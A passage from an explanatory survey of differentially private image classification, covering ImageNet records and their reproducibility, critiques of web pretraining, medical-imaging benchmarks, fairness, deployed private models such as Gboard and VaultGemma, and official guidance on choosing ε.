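The best result that outsiders could reproduce from public images is therefore 77.1%, about 11 points below the record. De and colleagues have released their DP-SGD code, along with the trained networks for their CIFAR results and their 32.4% from-scratch ImageNet run. Outsiders can inspect the private stage of the JFT results but cannot rerun it. They also have to trust Google's researchers that no ImageNet photographs remain in JFT. The first attempt to remove them went wrong.

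Results are rarely reproduced exactly, even when everything is public. For example, the recipe that originally reached 32.4% accuracy reached 30.2% when rerun. Bao and Bindschaedler note that results from the original JAX code and its PyTorch version typically differ by one or two percentage points.

### The public leaderboard

Mokhtari and colleagues maintain an online leaderboard for private image classification. Each entry gives ε, δ, the accountant and any public images used. New entries start as unverified. Anyone can then submit a change to the leaderboard's code repository, stating that they reproduced the result and believe the privacy proof is correct. The proof needs its own check because a mistake in it does not show up in the accuracy.

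The leaderboard's verification column appears to be empty for every ImageNet entry, and the list is years out of date. For training without public images, it includes only the 32.4% result from April 2022, not the later 39.2% or 39.4%. For pretraining on any public images, its best private entry is the 86.7% by De and colleagues, which it attributes to an NF-ResNet although an NFNet-F3 produced it. It omits the 88.0% and 88.5% results, even though it includes chest X-ray results from the same paper as the 88.5%.

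## Tests on medical and other images, and the dispute over public data

Repeating an ImageNet experiment can confirm its accuracy but cannot show whether the method would work on a hospital's scans. The network that set the 88.5% record was trained on four billion web photographs and then classified more web photographs. Critics doubt that this counts as private learning, and tests on medical images support them in part. At an ε of 8 or 9, private training lowered one research group's chest X-ray scores by less than two points. Two other groups, which also pretrained on everyday photographs and trained every layer, lost about five and about twelve points.

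### Photographs that people did not mean to share

Tramèr, Kamath and Carlini (2022), in *Position*, question the assumption that images on the open web need no protection. People who post a photograph or a phone number for one purpose do not expect a company to train a model on it. Others post things about them without asking, and badly secured surveillance cameras stream footage to anyone. ImageNet contains pictures of children and of nudity. The creators of LAION-5B, a public collection of web images, withdrew it because it had indexed images of child sexual abuse.

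Their main example is a man they call Peter W., whose phone number the language model GPT-2 can reproduce because he once included it in a report to the government. Suppose a company fine-tunes GPT-2 on its customers' messages at ε = 0.1 and advertises the result as privacy-preserving. The claim is correct for the messages, but the model still completes "The phone number of Peter W. is" with his number. The company could only reply that his data was not in the set it had chosen to protect. Tramèr and his co-authors fear that such cases would also reduce public trust in differential privacy where it covers all the data, as in the US census.

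Tramèr and colleagues argue that a model does further harm even when the number is already online, because it spreads the information much further. They compare this to doxing, which is harmful even when anyone who searched hard enough could already find the details.

The examples all involve text. An image classifier leaks less directly because it outputs scores for a list of labels, not images. Its weights can still retain information about training images, as the reconstruction attacks on CIFAR-10 showed. The objection to calling such a model "private" applies to classifiers as much as to chatbots, because the guarantee covers the 1.28 million ImageNet photographs but none of the four billion in JFT.

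Developers could pretrain on curated images, ask for consent, or pretrain with differential privacy, as ViP and DP-Cap did on captioned web images. But a guarantee for each record is too weak to protect a sensitive fact that appears in many records.

### ImageNet as a subset of the web

Even if the pretraining images were harmless, many experiments would have a second problem, because they fine-tune on "private" images that closely resemble the "public" ones. All ten CIFAR-10 classes also appear in ImageNet, so a network pretrained on ImageNet can already recognize cats and airplanes, and private training on CIFAR-10 mostly adapts it to small, blurry pictures. JFT and ImageNet are both collections of labelled web photographs. When a network is pretrained on JFT and fine-tuned on ImageNet, the supposedly private dataset is also the easier one to obtain, because anyone can download ImageNet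 and only Google has JFT.

Google Research's *Leveraging transfer learning for large scale differentially private image classification* defends testing on ImageNet because the task is hard even without privacy and other researchers can use the data. Both claims are true, but neither makes ImageNet resemble sensitive data. Tramèr and colleagues warn that such tests mix up progress in private learning with progress in ordinary pretraining. The fine-tuning results on ImageNet support this, since almost ten of the eleven points that De and colleagues gained at ε = 8 came from better pretrained networks.

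Tramèr and colleagues describe two possible worlds. In "Transfermania", public data represents sensitive tasks well, so a pretrained model needs little or no private training. In "Privacyland", public data represents them badly, and web pretraining helps little. They argue that only experiments on data resembling real sensitive data can show which world we live in.

### Classifying ImageNet without training on it

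Some models can do zero-shot classification on ImageNet, meaning they classify its images without using any of its labelled training images. CLIP and its successors consist of two networks trained together on captioned web images. One turns images into vectors, the other turns text into vectors, and training pulls the vectors of matching images and captions together. To classify a photograph, the model compares the photograph's vector with the vectors for 1,000 phrases such as "a photo of a dolphin" and picks the closest.

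Zero-shot classification has ε = 0 because it never uses the protected images. A private run at ε = 8 therefore has to beat the zero-shot score to show that the protected images helped.

The best zero-shot score on the public leaderboard for private image classification is 80.1%, from a ViT-G/14 that the OpenCLIP project trained on LAION-2B, a set of about two billion captioned images. That entry is out of date, since *Perception Encoder* (2025), a paper on a family of image models from Meta, compares several stronger models.

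| Model | Training images | Weights | Zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoCa | 4.8 billion | proprietary | 86.3% |
| LiT-22B | 15 billion | proprietary | 85.9% |
| BASIC | 6.6 billion | proprietary | 85.7% |
| Perception Encoder, largest version | 5.4 billion | open | 85.4% |
| SigLIP 2, largest version | 10 billion | open | 85.0% |
| OpenCLIP ViT-G/14 | about 2 billion | open | 80.1% |

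The comparison leaves out *M2-Encoder* (2024), a model with ten billion parameters that reached 88.5%. Image models have improved since, so the best score today is probably higher.

The 88.5% figure happens to match the private record at ε = 8, and it is higher than the best private result at ε = 1, 86.8%. The comparison is even less favorable to private training outside Google. The best private result that others could reproduce from public images is 77.1%, but they can download a model that scores 85.4% without training on ImageNet.

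Private fine-tuning may still be useful, even on ImageNet. The zero-shot models and the privately fine-tuned ones are different networks, and labelled examples would probably improve a zero-shot model too. Measuring that improvement would require comparing one network's zero-shot accuracy with its accuracy after private fine-tuning. None of the groups behind the ImageNet records has reported that comparison.

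### Copies of ImageNet on the web

The ImageNet photographs came from the web, so a later web scrape can easily include them. A zero-shot model trained on that scrape still has ε = 0 with respect to the ImageNet files, but this value doesn't measure what the model reveals about the people in the photographs. To support a claim that the model protects ImageNet's training images, the scraped data would need the same cleaning as JFT.

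A network can learn the right distinctions from a collection whose labels resemble ImageNet's, even after copies of ImageNet's pictures are removed. *Perception Encoder* describes JFT-3B, an earlier version of Google's collection that several of the proprietary models used, as "likely tuned for ImageNet".

Zero-shot scores are much lower on images that are rare on the web. BASIC, with 85.7% on ImageNet, gets 59.6% on PCam, a two-way test for tumours in tissue images where guessing would get about 50%. Mokhtari and colleagues ran the OpenCLIP model from the table on two medical datasets and scored it by AUC, the chance that a model ranks a random positive image above a random negative one. It got 59.1 on chest X-rays and 50.7 on photographs of the retina, where guessing would get 50. They compare this with a zero-shot accuracy of 99.75% on CIFAR-10, but that number is probably an AUC too,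 because their other CIFAR-10 entries pair AUCs of about 99.7 with accuracies of about 94%. Even so, the model does far better on CIFAR-10 than on the medical images. Without training on the private images, these models do little better than guessing on chest X-rays, so medical datasets test private learning in a way that ImageNet with web pretraining does not.

### Large models and outside servers

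The third objection concerns the people who use the finished model. To reach the accuracy a task needs, a developer could fine-tune a very large pretrained network under differential privacy or train a small network without privacy. The small network can run on the user's own device, but it may leak its training data. The large one protects the training data, but users may have to upload their own images to someone else's server. In that case, Tramèr and colleagues argue, differential privacy protects the people in the training data at the expense of the model's users. Training can pose the same problem, because people must hand over their data if the network is too large to fine-tune on their devices. Encryption methods that would let a server compute on images it cannot read are still several orders of magnitude too slow for large models.

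This is their weakest objection when applied to image classifiers. They say the leading private ImageNet models use over 250 million parameters and 100 billion FLOPs per image, but concede that a high-end consumer graphics card can run one. NFNet-F0, which Berrada and colleagues used for chest X-rays, has 72 million parameters, or about 0.3 gigabytes of weights, which fits on an ordinary hospital computer. The objection is much stronger for language models, which are thousands of times larger.

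### The reply from chest X-rays

To address the second objection, Berrada and colleagues pretrained NFNet-F0 on the everyday photographs in ImageNet-21K, then privately fine-tuned all its layers on chest X-rays, which look very different. They used two X-ray datasets, CheXpert, with about 224,000 images, and MIMIC-CXR, with about 377,000. The task is to identify which of several conditions, such as an enlarged heart or fluid around the lungs, each X-ray shows. They also fine-tuned NFNet-F3 on Places-365, the set of scene photographs.

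| Dataset | Pretraining | ε = 1 | ε = 8 | Same network without privacy | Best published without privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CheXpert (AUC) | ImageNet-21K | 86.3 | 89.2 | 90.0 | 93.0 |
| MIMIC-CXR (AUC) | ImageNet-21K | 76.4 | 79.5 | 81.1 | 84.0 |
| Places-365 (accuracy) | JFT-4B | – | 58.2% | 60.8% | 60.7% |
| Places-365 (accuracy) | ImageNet-21K | – | 56.6% | – | 60.7% |

Private training at ε = 8 lowered the CheXpert score by 0.7 points, but the official test set has 668 images, too few to measure that difference precisely. The loss of 1.6 points on MIMIC-CXR is better evidence because that test used about 32,000 images. At ε = 1, the losses were 3.6 points on CheXpert and 4.7 on MIMIC-CXR. The best published non-private models score higher than the private model at ε = 8, by 3.8 points on CheXpert and 4.5 on MIMIC-CXR, partly because they combine several networks or first divide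 the X-ray into regions. The privacy guarantee covers each X-ray, not each patient, and CheXpert has about 3.5 X-rays per patient.

Places-365 provides weaker evidence against the critics than the X-rays do. Its photographs come from the web, as JFT's do, and a collection of four billion web images will contain many similar scenes, such as kitchens and railway stations. But Places-365, like the X-rays, required training the whole network, which shows that ImageNet makes private fine-tuning look easier than it is even for ordinary photographs.

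In a later version of their critique, Tramèr and colleagues accept the X-ray results as evidence for Transfermania. They also point out that there is no run trained privately from scratch, which is needed to tell how much the public pretraining helped.

### Lower scores on X-rays and retinal images

Mokhtari and colleagues, who include Tramèr and Kamath, ran such baselines as part of a proposal for new benchmarks. They recommend CheXpert together with EyePACS, a set of about 35,000 training photographs of the retina graded for damage from diabetes. Researchers would report results at ε = 1, 3, 5 and 8, with δ set to the largest power of ten that does not exceed 1/n. They would also state which of four categories of public data they used: none, ImageNet, LAION-2B or any data. Zero-shot results would count in the last category with ε = 0, so a result at ε = 8 could not be called a record if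 a model with no private training already beat it.

The table gives their AUCs at ε = 8, averaged over three runs. The Wide-ResNet was pretrained on ImageNet photographs shrunk to 32 × 32 pixels.

| Starting point | Trained privately | CheXpert | EyePACS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wide-ResNet, random weights | all layers | 78.7 | 57.7 |
| Handcrafted features | small convolutional network | 79.7 | 67.4 |
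| Wide-ResNet, ImageNet | last layer | 75.5 | 69.1 |
| Wide-ResNet, ImageNet | all layers | 82.6 | 80.8 |
| ViT-G/14, LAION-2B | two new layers on frozen features | 82.3 | 72.3 |

Pretraining on ImageNet raised the Wide-ResNet's score by 23 points on EyePACS but only four on CheXpert. After a few improvements to their training recipe, handcrafted features, which use no public images, reached 82.2 on CheXpert at ε = 3, higher than any pretrained network in this study at the same ε. Pretraining may have helped more on EyePACS partly because that dataset has only a sixth as many training images as CheXpert, and a network trained from scratch needs many.

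The comparison of layers matches what Berrada's group found. Training only the last layer, the method behind the ImageNet record, scored seven points below full fine-tuning on CheXpert and almost twelve below it on EyePACS. A hospital planning a private model should therefore not assume that the hour of chip time last-layer training takes on ImageNet will be enough.

### Why CheXpert scores are 82 in one paper and 89 in another

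The two groups used the same dataset at the same ε and ended almost seven points apart. Their set-ups differ in nearly every respect.

| | Berrada and colleagues | Mokhtari and colleagues, whole network | Mokhtari and colleagues, frozen features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network | NFNet-F0 | Wide-ResNet-28-10 | ViT-G/14 |
| Pretraining images | 14 million, 224 pixels wide | 1.28 million, 32 pixels wide | about 2 billion, with captions |
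| Trained privately | all layers | all layers | two new layers |
| Batch size | 4,096 | 1,024 | 1,024 |
| Passes through the X-rays | 55 | 20 | 20 |
| AUC at ε = 8 | 89.2 | 82.6 | 82.3 |
| AUC without privacy | 90.0 | 87.6 | 82.3 |

With frozen ViT-G/14 features, privacy caused no measurable loss of accuracy (82.27% with it and 82.28% without). The features, which were learned from captioned web images, limited the accuracy that two new layers could reach with or without noise.

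With privacy, the whole Wide-ResNet scores 6.7 points below NFNet-F0. Of that gap, 2.4 points are present without privacy and reflect the weaker network and pretraining. The other 4.3 points come from a larger loss to privacy, 5.0 points against 0.7. The training schedule probably explains much of this larger loss. With batches of 1,024 and 20 passes, the noise multiplier σ at ε = 8 is only about 0.6 by a rough calculation, which is low enough to waste privacy budget. Berrada and colleagues used σ = 0.91 with batches four times as large, so the noise in each averaged update, relative to the clipping length, was about 2.6 times smaller.

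This division is approximate because nobody has changed one factor at a time. Mokhtari and colleagues suggest testing a large NFNet on their benchmarks, which would help. Until someone does, it is better to treat the 82 as the result of a modest, standardized recipe than as the limit of private learning on X-rays, and the 89 as the result of careful tuning by a well-resourced team.

### Training techniques that did not carry over

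De and colleagues raised CIFAR-10 accuracy from 50.8% to 79.7% with five changes to DP-SGD. Mokhtari and colleagues tried the same changes in the same order on the medical datasets at ε = 3 and kept only those that helped.

Normalization was the most valuable change here, as it was on CIFAR-10. It raised a small network on handcrafted features from 57.1 to 66.4 on EyePACS, and a linear classifier on ViT-G/14 features from 66.5 to 72.0. Subtracting each channel's average and dividing by its spread, both estimated with a little of the privacy budget, sometimes worked better than group normalization.

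The other four changes moved most scores by less than a point, and some scores fell. Raising the batch size from 1,024 to 4,096 helped in 80% of the CheXpert experiments but not on EyePACS, where a fixed number of passes over a small dataset left too few training steps. With more passes, larger batches helped there too, at least with handcrafted features. Weight standardization helped on CheXpert but not on EyePACS. Adding altered copies of each image raised accuracy by 7.2 points on CIFAR-10 but mostly lowered the EyePACS scores, though the EyePACS test used four or eight copies instead of sixteen and the alterations were the usual crops and mirror flips. Someone starting on a new sensitive dataset can copy the normalization with some confidence but should expect to tune the rest, which uses up privacy budget.

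### Pretraining on X-rays instead of photographs

If natural photographs prepare a network poorly for X-rays, pretraining on other X-rays should help. Tayebi Arasteh, Farajiamiri and colleagues (2026) tested this on 591,884 chest X-rays from five datasets in four countries, in *The pretraining domain outweighs the training objective in setting the privacy-utility trade-off*. They used the same 49.5-million-parameter network, a ConvNeXt-Small, and changed only its starting weights. The table gives AUCs averaged over the five datasets.

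| Starting weights | ε ≤ 1 | ε ≤ 9 | No privacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 52.1 | 52.9 | 63.9 |
| ImageNet, with labels | 66.8 | 72.6 | 84.6 |
| DINOv3, 1.7 billion web images without labels | 73.2 | 75.4 | 85.7 |
| MIMIC-CXR, with labels, pretrained privately | 77.2 | 77.9 | 84.4 |
| MIMIC-CXR, with labels, pretrained without privacy | 82.1 | 83.0 | 87.1 |

Without privacy, the choice of pretrained network mattered little, and the best beat the one pretrained on ImageNet by only 2.6 points. At ε ≤ 1, the lead was 15.3 points. Ordinary pretraining on X-rays came first in 24 of the 25 combinations of dataset and privacy setting and tied with DINOv3 in the other. The lead was largest on the smallest dataset, VinDr-CXR (12,000 training X-rays), where it was 31 points at ε ≤ 1. *Differential privacy representation geometry for medical image analysis*, described earlier, also found that a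 network pretrained on MIMIC outperformed DINOv3.

Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues conclude that the kind of image matters more than the method of pretraining. Switching from ImageNet pretraining to X-ray pretraining gained 2.2 to 3.7 times as much as switching from ImageNet to DINOv3. DINOv3 also learned from over a thousand times as many images as ImageNet has, which complicates the comparison. But that should have favoured DINOv3, so it strengthens the conclusion. They did not test a network pretrained on X-rays without labels.

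The first objection applies again here because the best pretraining data consists of patients' X-rays, which are harder to justify treating as public than web photographs. Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues therefore also pretrained on MIMIC-CXR with DP-SGD, so that a privacy guarantee covers those patients' images as well. This lowered the average by about five points at every budget, but it was still four points higher than DINOv3's at ε ≤ 1. On one dataset, UKA-CXR, DINOv3 had caught up by ε ≤ 6. An organization with access to a related medical archive can therefore avoid using unprotected patient data, at a moderate loss of accuracy.

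The ImageNet row also bears on Berrada's reply to the critics. After pretraining on labelled everyday photographs, the ConvNeXt lost 12 points on average at ε ≤ 9. On CheXpert it fell from 81.8 to 69.3, while NFNet-F0 lost 0.7 at ε = 8. The scores are not comparable, since Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues tested on 29,321 X-rays and averaged over a different set of findings, but the losses should be roughly comparable. Pretraining on natural images can evidently work for X-rays, but two later groups who tried it with other networks and recipes had much larger losses from private training. The small loss seems to depend on details that other researchers have not yet identified, although the NFNet code and the ImageNet-21K weights are public.

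### Accuracy gaps between groups of patients

A private model can be accurate on average and still do poorly on minority groups. Clipping shrinks the large gradients that unusual images produce, and noise obscures signals that only a few images share, so small groups are likely to lose the most accuracy. Berrada and colleagues list four earlier experiments that found this, with accuracy gaps of about 12 points on face images, 7 and 20 on photographs of celebrities, and up to 10 on handwritten digits and CIFAR-10 classes. The 20-point gap arose in smile detection when the training set was 70% one sex and 30% the other. In theory, too, a useful classifier cannot satisfy pure differential privacy and also give every group exactly equal true-positive rates.

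Berrada and colleagues found no such penalty in their X-ray models. They defined a group's disparity as the AUC for all patients minus the AUC for the group, and computed it on MIMIC-CXR by sex, age, race and type of insurance, and for combinations such as older women. Across 20 training runs at ε = 8, the average difference in disparity between the private and non-private models was close to zero for both large and small groups. The difference varied more for small groups, so an individual hospital could still get a private model with larger disparities. Results were similar on CheXpert, where the records give only age and sex.

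The two bodies of evidence are consistent if disparities between groups depend on a model's overall accuracy. The earlier private models were much less accurate than their non-private counterparts, while the X-ray models were almost as accurate. Berrada and colleagues propose this explanation, and their own data partly support it. On MIMIC-CXR, the largest disparity shrank as ε rose from 0.5 to 8. But the non-private models had larger disparities than the private ones for age and insurance and smaller ones for race and sex, so accuracy cannot be the full explanation. If the explanation is right, the reassuring X-ray results may not apply to a model that loses 12 points of accuracy to privacy.

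A private model can still be unfair even if its disparities are similar to those of an ordinary model. Ordinary X-ray models already miss disease more often in Black and Hispanic patients, patients under 20 and patients on Medicaid, the US public insurance for people with low incomes, and a private model that matches them has the same problem. AUC also does not measure errors at the specific threshold a clinic uses to decide when to act, and missed diagnoses depend on that threshold. Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues divided patients by sex and three age bands and examined the worst-off group. Under private training, that group scored highest when the network was pretrained on X-rays, the same choice of pretraining images that raised the average score.

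## What deployed private models show

No organization is publicly known to use a large image classifier trained with differential privacy. Damien Desfontaines's *A list of real-world uses of differential privacy* covers dozens of systems, and none of those with fully published privacy parameters is an image classifier. The private models that companies run or have released handle text, and Apple's private photo feature counts pictures instead of training a network on them.

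| System | Size | ε | δ | Unit protected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google's Gboard, English typing model (2026) | up to 10 million parameters | about 4.7 | 10⁻¹⁰ | one device |
| Apple Photos, popular scenes | 4.5 million counts, no trained network | 1 | 1.5 × 10⁻⁷ | not stated |
| VaultGemma (2025) | 1 billion parameters | 2.0 | 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ | one sequence of 1,024 tokens |

### Google's keyboard models

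Gboard, Google's keyboard for Android phones, uses language models trained on what people type to correct typing and suggest the next word. In *Federated Learning of Gboard Language Models with Differential Privacy*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) describe more than twenty such models that Google trained privately, with the help of pretraining on public data, and put into use. They also announced that every future neural language model in the keyboard would need a privacy guarantee.

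Google reports the guarantee as a single number, ρ, from a variant called zero-concentrated differential privacy. It converts to the usual pair by

ε = ρ + 2√(ρ ln(1/δ)),

which is the approximation by Sander and colleagues with ρ in place of η². The 2023 models had ρ between 0.2 and 2. Desfontaines lists newer ones between 0.014 and 0.15, and gives ε between 0.69 and 10.61 depending on the language. The list has δ = 10⁻⁵ in one place and 10⁻¹⁰ in another. The larger value fits better, since the highest listed ρ, 1.86, gives ε ≈ 11 at δ = 10⁻⁵ and about 15 at 10⁻¹⁰. For one English model, *Differential Privacy Configurations Comparative Analysis* (2025) gives ε = 4.79 at δ = 10⁻¹⁰.

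*Toward provably private learning from federated data* (Daly, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes Google's newest system. In earlier systems, each phone computed its own gradients, which limited the size of the model. Now phones encrypt their training data and upload it once. Secure hardware on Google's servers decrypts the data only for a training program that Google has posted in a public log, so outsiders can read the code that adds the noise. Daly and colleagues acknowledge that such hardware has known weaknesses.

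Google tested an English model from this system on live users, with 3.5 million devices in each arm. Its ρ was 0.215 (ε of about 4.7 at δ = 10⁻¹⁰), compared with 0.641 (ε of about 8.3) for the model already in use. Typing speed and the share of words that users corrected stayed about the same. The older model was also private, so the test shows that Google could strengthen the privacy guarantee with no visible loss of quality, but it doesn't measure how much accuracy is lost compared with a non-private model.

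De and colleagues' largest ImageNet last-layer run has ρ ≈ 1, almost five times that of the new Gboard model, and its guarantee covers one image instead of everything a device contributes. The keyboard models are also far smaller than NFNet-F3 and learn from millions of phones.

### Apple's photo counts

Apple's Photos app chooses a key picture for each collection it assembles. To choose well, it needs to know what people tend to photograph in a given place. Apple's *Learning Iconic Scenes with Differential Privacy* explains how the company collects this information from users who opt in:

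1. A network on the phone labels each photo with categories such as "person" or "sky".
2. The phone picks one pair of place and category at random, such as Central Park and "person", and encodes it as a string of zeros with a single one.
3. It flips each bit with some probability and splits the result into two shares, each meaningless alone, which go to separate servers.
4. Each server adds up the shares from 150,000 devices. Combining the two totals gives noisy counts.

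The method has produced frequencies for 4.5 million pairs. Apple's account does not describe private training of the network that labels the photos, so the feature provides no evidence about DP-SGD. Desfontaines notes that Apple does not specify the privacy unit. Each phone sends only one pair per round of counting but can take part in several rounds, and Apple lists precise privacy accounting across rounds as future work.

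### VaultGemma

VaultGemma, a language model from Google, is the clearest public example of private training from random weights at scale. Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues (2025, *VaultGemma*) trained it on the same 13 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) as an earlier non-private model and released the weights. They ran DP-SGD for 100,000 steps on 2,048 chips, with about 518,000 sequences per batch and a noise multiplier of 0.61. They sampled the batches almost exactly as their privacy proof assumes, unlike the ImageNet runs that used shuffled batches.

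By the formula for noise length, the noise in each of VaultGemma's updates is only about 0.04 times the clipping length, although it covers a billion weights. The ratio was 0.05 for the ImageNet final layer, which has two million weights. VaultGemma's ratio is this low because its 13 trillion training tokens make nearly 13 billion sequences, about ten thousand times as many examples as ImageNet has.

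Even so, the model is much weaker than Google's non-private Gemma 3 of the same size. On HellaSwag, where a model picks the most plausible continuation of a passage, it scored 39.1%, against 61.0% for Gemma 3 and 47.9% for the much older GPT-2. On TriviaQA, a test of factual knowledge, it scored 11.2%, against 39.8% for Gemma 3 and 6.0% for GPT-2. Sinha and colleagues say today's private models are comparable to non-private ones from about five years earlier.

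VaultGemma was also tested for repeating its training text. The test used about a million training samples, gave the model 50 tokens from each, and checked whether it produced the next 50. All the non-private Gemma models reproduced training text at a detectable rate, but VaultGemma never did, even when small differences were allowed. This is consistent with the privacy guarantee but does not measure how tight it is.

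The guarantee covers one sequence. A document could enter the training mixture up to seven times, and a long document fills several sequences that count separately. A fact that appears on many web pages therefore gets much less protection than the ε = 2 guarantee gives a single sequence.

### Protection per image and per person

Private ImageNet training has the same limitation, but nobody has to face it there because researchers do not track who appears in the photographs. A hospital knows exactly which X-rays belong to which patient. The group-privacy rule says how far a guarantee for one record extends to k records from the same person. If a model is (ε, δ)-private for one image, then for k images the guarantee is

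(kε, k·e^((k−1)ε)·δ).

If a patient has four X-rays in the training set of a model with ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁶ per image, the patient's ε is 4 and δ is 4 × e³ × 10⁻⁶ ≈ 8 × 10⁻⁵. Including the patient can change the probability of an outcome by a factor of 55, compared with 2.7 for a single image. With the ImageNet settings of ε = 8 and δ = 8 × 10⁻⁷, the same calculation gives ε = 32 and a δ far above 1, so it provides no privacy guarantee.

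The rule is pessimistic for Gaussian noise, where μ grows in proportion to k, the number of images from one person. The ImageNet last-layer run had μ ≈ 1.43, so an attacker starting at even odds could correctly tell whether one image was in the training set at most 76% of the time. If one person contributed four images, μ is about 5.7 and the limit for detecting all four together is 99.8%.

A hospital can fix this by limiting what each patient contributes. Near and Darais (2023), in *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees*, a draft from the US standards agency NIST, explain that keeping up to k records per person requires k times as much noise for the same ε. Another option is to treat each patient as one record by averaging the gradients of all their X-rays before clipping, as De and colleagues do with altered copies of one image. On CheXpert, which has 3.5 X-rays per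 patient, this would leave fewer records and make the noise in each averaged update about 3.5 times larger.

Google's engineers face the same problem when a phone takes part in several rounds of training. In one comparison by Daly and colleagues, the old system could use a phone in up to eight of 5,000 rounds. The new system had 11.8 million uploads from the start and could spread them evenly, so no phone took part more than three times. For the same ρ of 0.232, the old schedule needed a noise multiplier of 9.54 and the new one needed 5.16.

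Retraining also adds to the privacy loss. ImageNet is fixed, but a hospital will want to retrain its model as new scans arrive, and each version will also use a patient's old scans. If every version has ρ ≈ 1, like the ImageNet run, five versions add up to ρ ≈ 5, raising ε from about 8.6 to about 22.

### A hospital with 5,000 images

Small datasets need much more noise than large ones for the same privacy guarantee. A batch of 1,000 images is a fifth of a 5,000-image dataset but less than a thousandth of ImageNet, and ε grows with that fraction. As derived earlier, at a fixed privacy budget the noise in each averaged update grows with √(dT)/N regardless of batch size, where d is the number of privately trained weights, T the number of steps and N the number of images.

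The table applies this rule with the privacy budget of the ImageNet last-layer run. The average clipped gradient can never be longer than 1.

| Training run | Images | Weights trained privately | Steps | Noise length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, last layer | 1.27 million | 2 million | 4,000 | 0.05 |
| Hospital, same classifier | 5,000 | 2 million | 4,000 | 12.5 |
| Hospital, yes-or-no classifier | 5,000 | 2,000 | 4,000 | 0.40 |
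| Hospital, yes-or-no classifier, short run | 5,000 | 2,000 | 100 | 0.06 |
| Hospital, all of NFNet-F0, short run | 5,000 | 72 million | 100 | 12 |

Copying the ImageNet recipe would multiply the noise by about 250. But a hospital that wants to detect one disease needs only one output, and a short run training a tiny classifier has about as much noise as the ImageNet run did. This works if the frozen features are good enough, which they often are not for medical images. In experiments by Mokhtari and colleagues, training only the last layer scored seven to twelve points below training the whole network. Training the whole network on 5,000 images brings the noise back to about 12. Noise length exaggerates the harm, as explained earlier, but the hospital still has little margin.

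One solution is better pretraining, and for X-rays the best starting point was a network pretrained on other X-rays. Another is pooling data, since ten hospitals of this size would together have a tenth of the noise. Daly and colleagues mention existing systems that train on the records of several hospitals.

### Official guidance on ε

In March 2025, NIST published its final guidance, Special Publication 800-226 (Near, Darais and colleagues, 2025), to help organizations judge claims about differential privacy. When NIST announced it, co-author Gary Howarth said, "There is no simple answer for how to balance privacy with usefulness."

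In the more specific 2023 draft, Near and Darais wrote that ε ≤ 1 gives strong protection in most cases. They considered protection less clear between 1 and 20, where many deployments fall, and wrote that values near the top of that range do not always protect people in experiments. They also considered the privacy unit more important than ε in many ways. By the draft's standard, the 86.8% ImageNet result at ε = 1 has strong protection per image, while the 88.5% result at ε = 8 is in the uncertain range.

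OpenDP, a Harvard project that builds open-source privacy tools, likewise finds few recommendations for choosing thresholds and says the choice often depends on context. Companies therefore set their own. Desfontaines cites a Microsoft blog post that suggests a company-wide standard of ε = 4 for private machine learning, covering each user's data over six months. Microsoft's Windows usage statistics use a smaller ε of 1.672, but it covers only six hours of one user's data. By simple addition, ε for a full day is about 6.7.

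On June 4, 2026, the US Secretary of Commerce, whose department includes NIST, issued an order that bans added noise from statistics published by the Census Bureau and the Bureau of Economic Analysis. The order presents the ban as part of providing accurate and objective information. Dwork (2026), in *An American privacy emergency*, expects the ban to make statistics less useful, weaken privacy protection, or both. Desfontaines, in *Banning noise will be a disaster for statistical data products*, argues that the Census Bureau chose differential privacy for the 2020 census because it kept the data more useful than the other methods that stopped a known attack. The ban does not apply to hospitals or companies that train models.

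### Why the public record is thin

Companies choose which privacy parameters to disclose. Google has said that it trains models for selecting text on Android with an ε "in the hundreds", but has given neither the exact value nor the privacy unit. It reported no parameters for a safety classifier that it trained on private synthetic text. Microsoft published ε = 4 for its suggested email replies without a privacy unit. Google also once shared data on people's movements at ε = 0.66, which covered whether a person made a trip between two particular areas in a particular week. Readers could easily have assumed that it covered all of a person's trips, and Google's researchers later clarified what it meant.

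In *Practitioners' Perspectives on a Differential Privacy Deployment Registry*, Nanayakkara, Ghazi and Vadhan (2025) studied a proposed remedy, a public register where organizations would record such choices. OpenDP announced a first version in *Launching the Differential Privacy Deployments Registry* (2025), and NIST has proposed to host it. Howarth's slides gave August 2026 as the approximate date for the NIST version.

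A register would still depend on organizations wanting to take part. A company that tried private training and gave up has little reason to say so, which makes the known deployments look more successful than a fair sample would. Successful deployments can also go unreported. A hospital that fine-tunes a classifier for its own scanners may never announce it, and a company may not want to draw attention to training on customers' photographs. The lack of a known deployed private image classifier could therefore reflect poor accuracy, a shortage of suitable data, legal caution or unreported deployments, and the public record is not enough to tell which.
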